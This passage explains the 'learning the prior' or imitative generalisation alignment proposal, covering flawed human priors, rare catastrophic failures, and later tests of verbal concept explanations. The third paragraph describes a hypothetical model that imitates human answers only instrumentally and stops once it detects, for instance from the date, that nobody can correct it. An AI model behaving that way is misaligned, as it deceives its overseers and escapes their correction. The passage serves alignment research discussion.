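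People's sense of plausibility may also be wrong, as when students preferred their own logic to a more accurate decision tree. For an unfamiliar subject such as protein folding, people may have no useful intuition. Strong evidence in the source data can correct a bad prior, but the procedure relies on the prior where those data don't distinguish between hypotheses, so a shared prejudice could pass into the target labels. People could reduce this risk by including their doubts in the prior and deferring to a network where its judgement has proved better than theirs, but they would need some way to recognise those situations.

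Correct labels and a random sample don't rule out rare failures, as Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in the comments on *Learning the prior*. Suppose a model gives a disastrous answer once in 100,000 cases. If people check 10,000 answers during training, they have a 90% chance of seeing no disaster. If the model then answers 100,000 questions, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Christiano agreed that the procedure guarantees only good quality on average and that rare failures need a separate remedy. He replied that without the procedure, people might not know which answers were good, so they couldn't get the right behaviour on average either.

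*Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that a model might imitate people's answers only as a means to some other goal, and stop once it detects that nobody can correct it. Training on a random sample of target cases wouldn't prevent this, because the model could still notice differences such as the date. The post also quotes Barnes, who said in 2021 that she didn't think there was "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work", although she thought the direction was right.

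The full imitative generalisation procedure still seems to be untested with people. Some later work tests whether a description in words captures what a model has learned from data. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes a method in which a language model learns a new word for a concept in a set of examples and then explains the word in ordinary language. The researchers then replace the new word with the explanation and check whether the model behaves the same way. This can expose an explanation that sounds right but leaves something out. However, the same model writes and reads the explanation, and it may respond to wording that means little to a person. A test of imitative generalisation would have to give people such explanations and measure how accurately they label cases from a new distribution.
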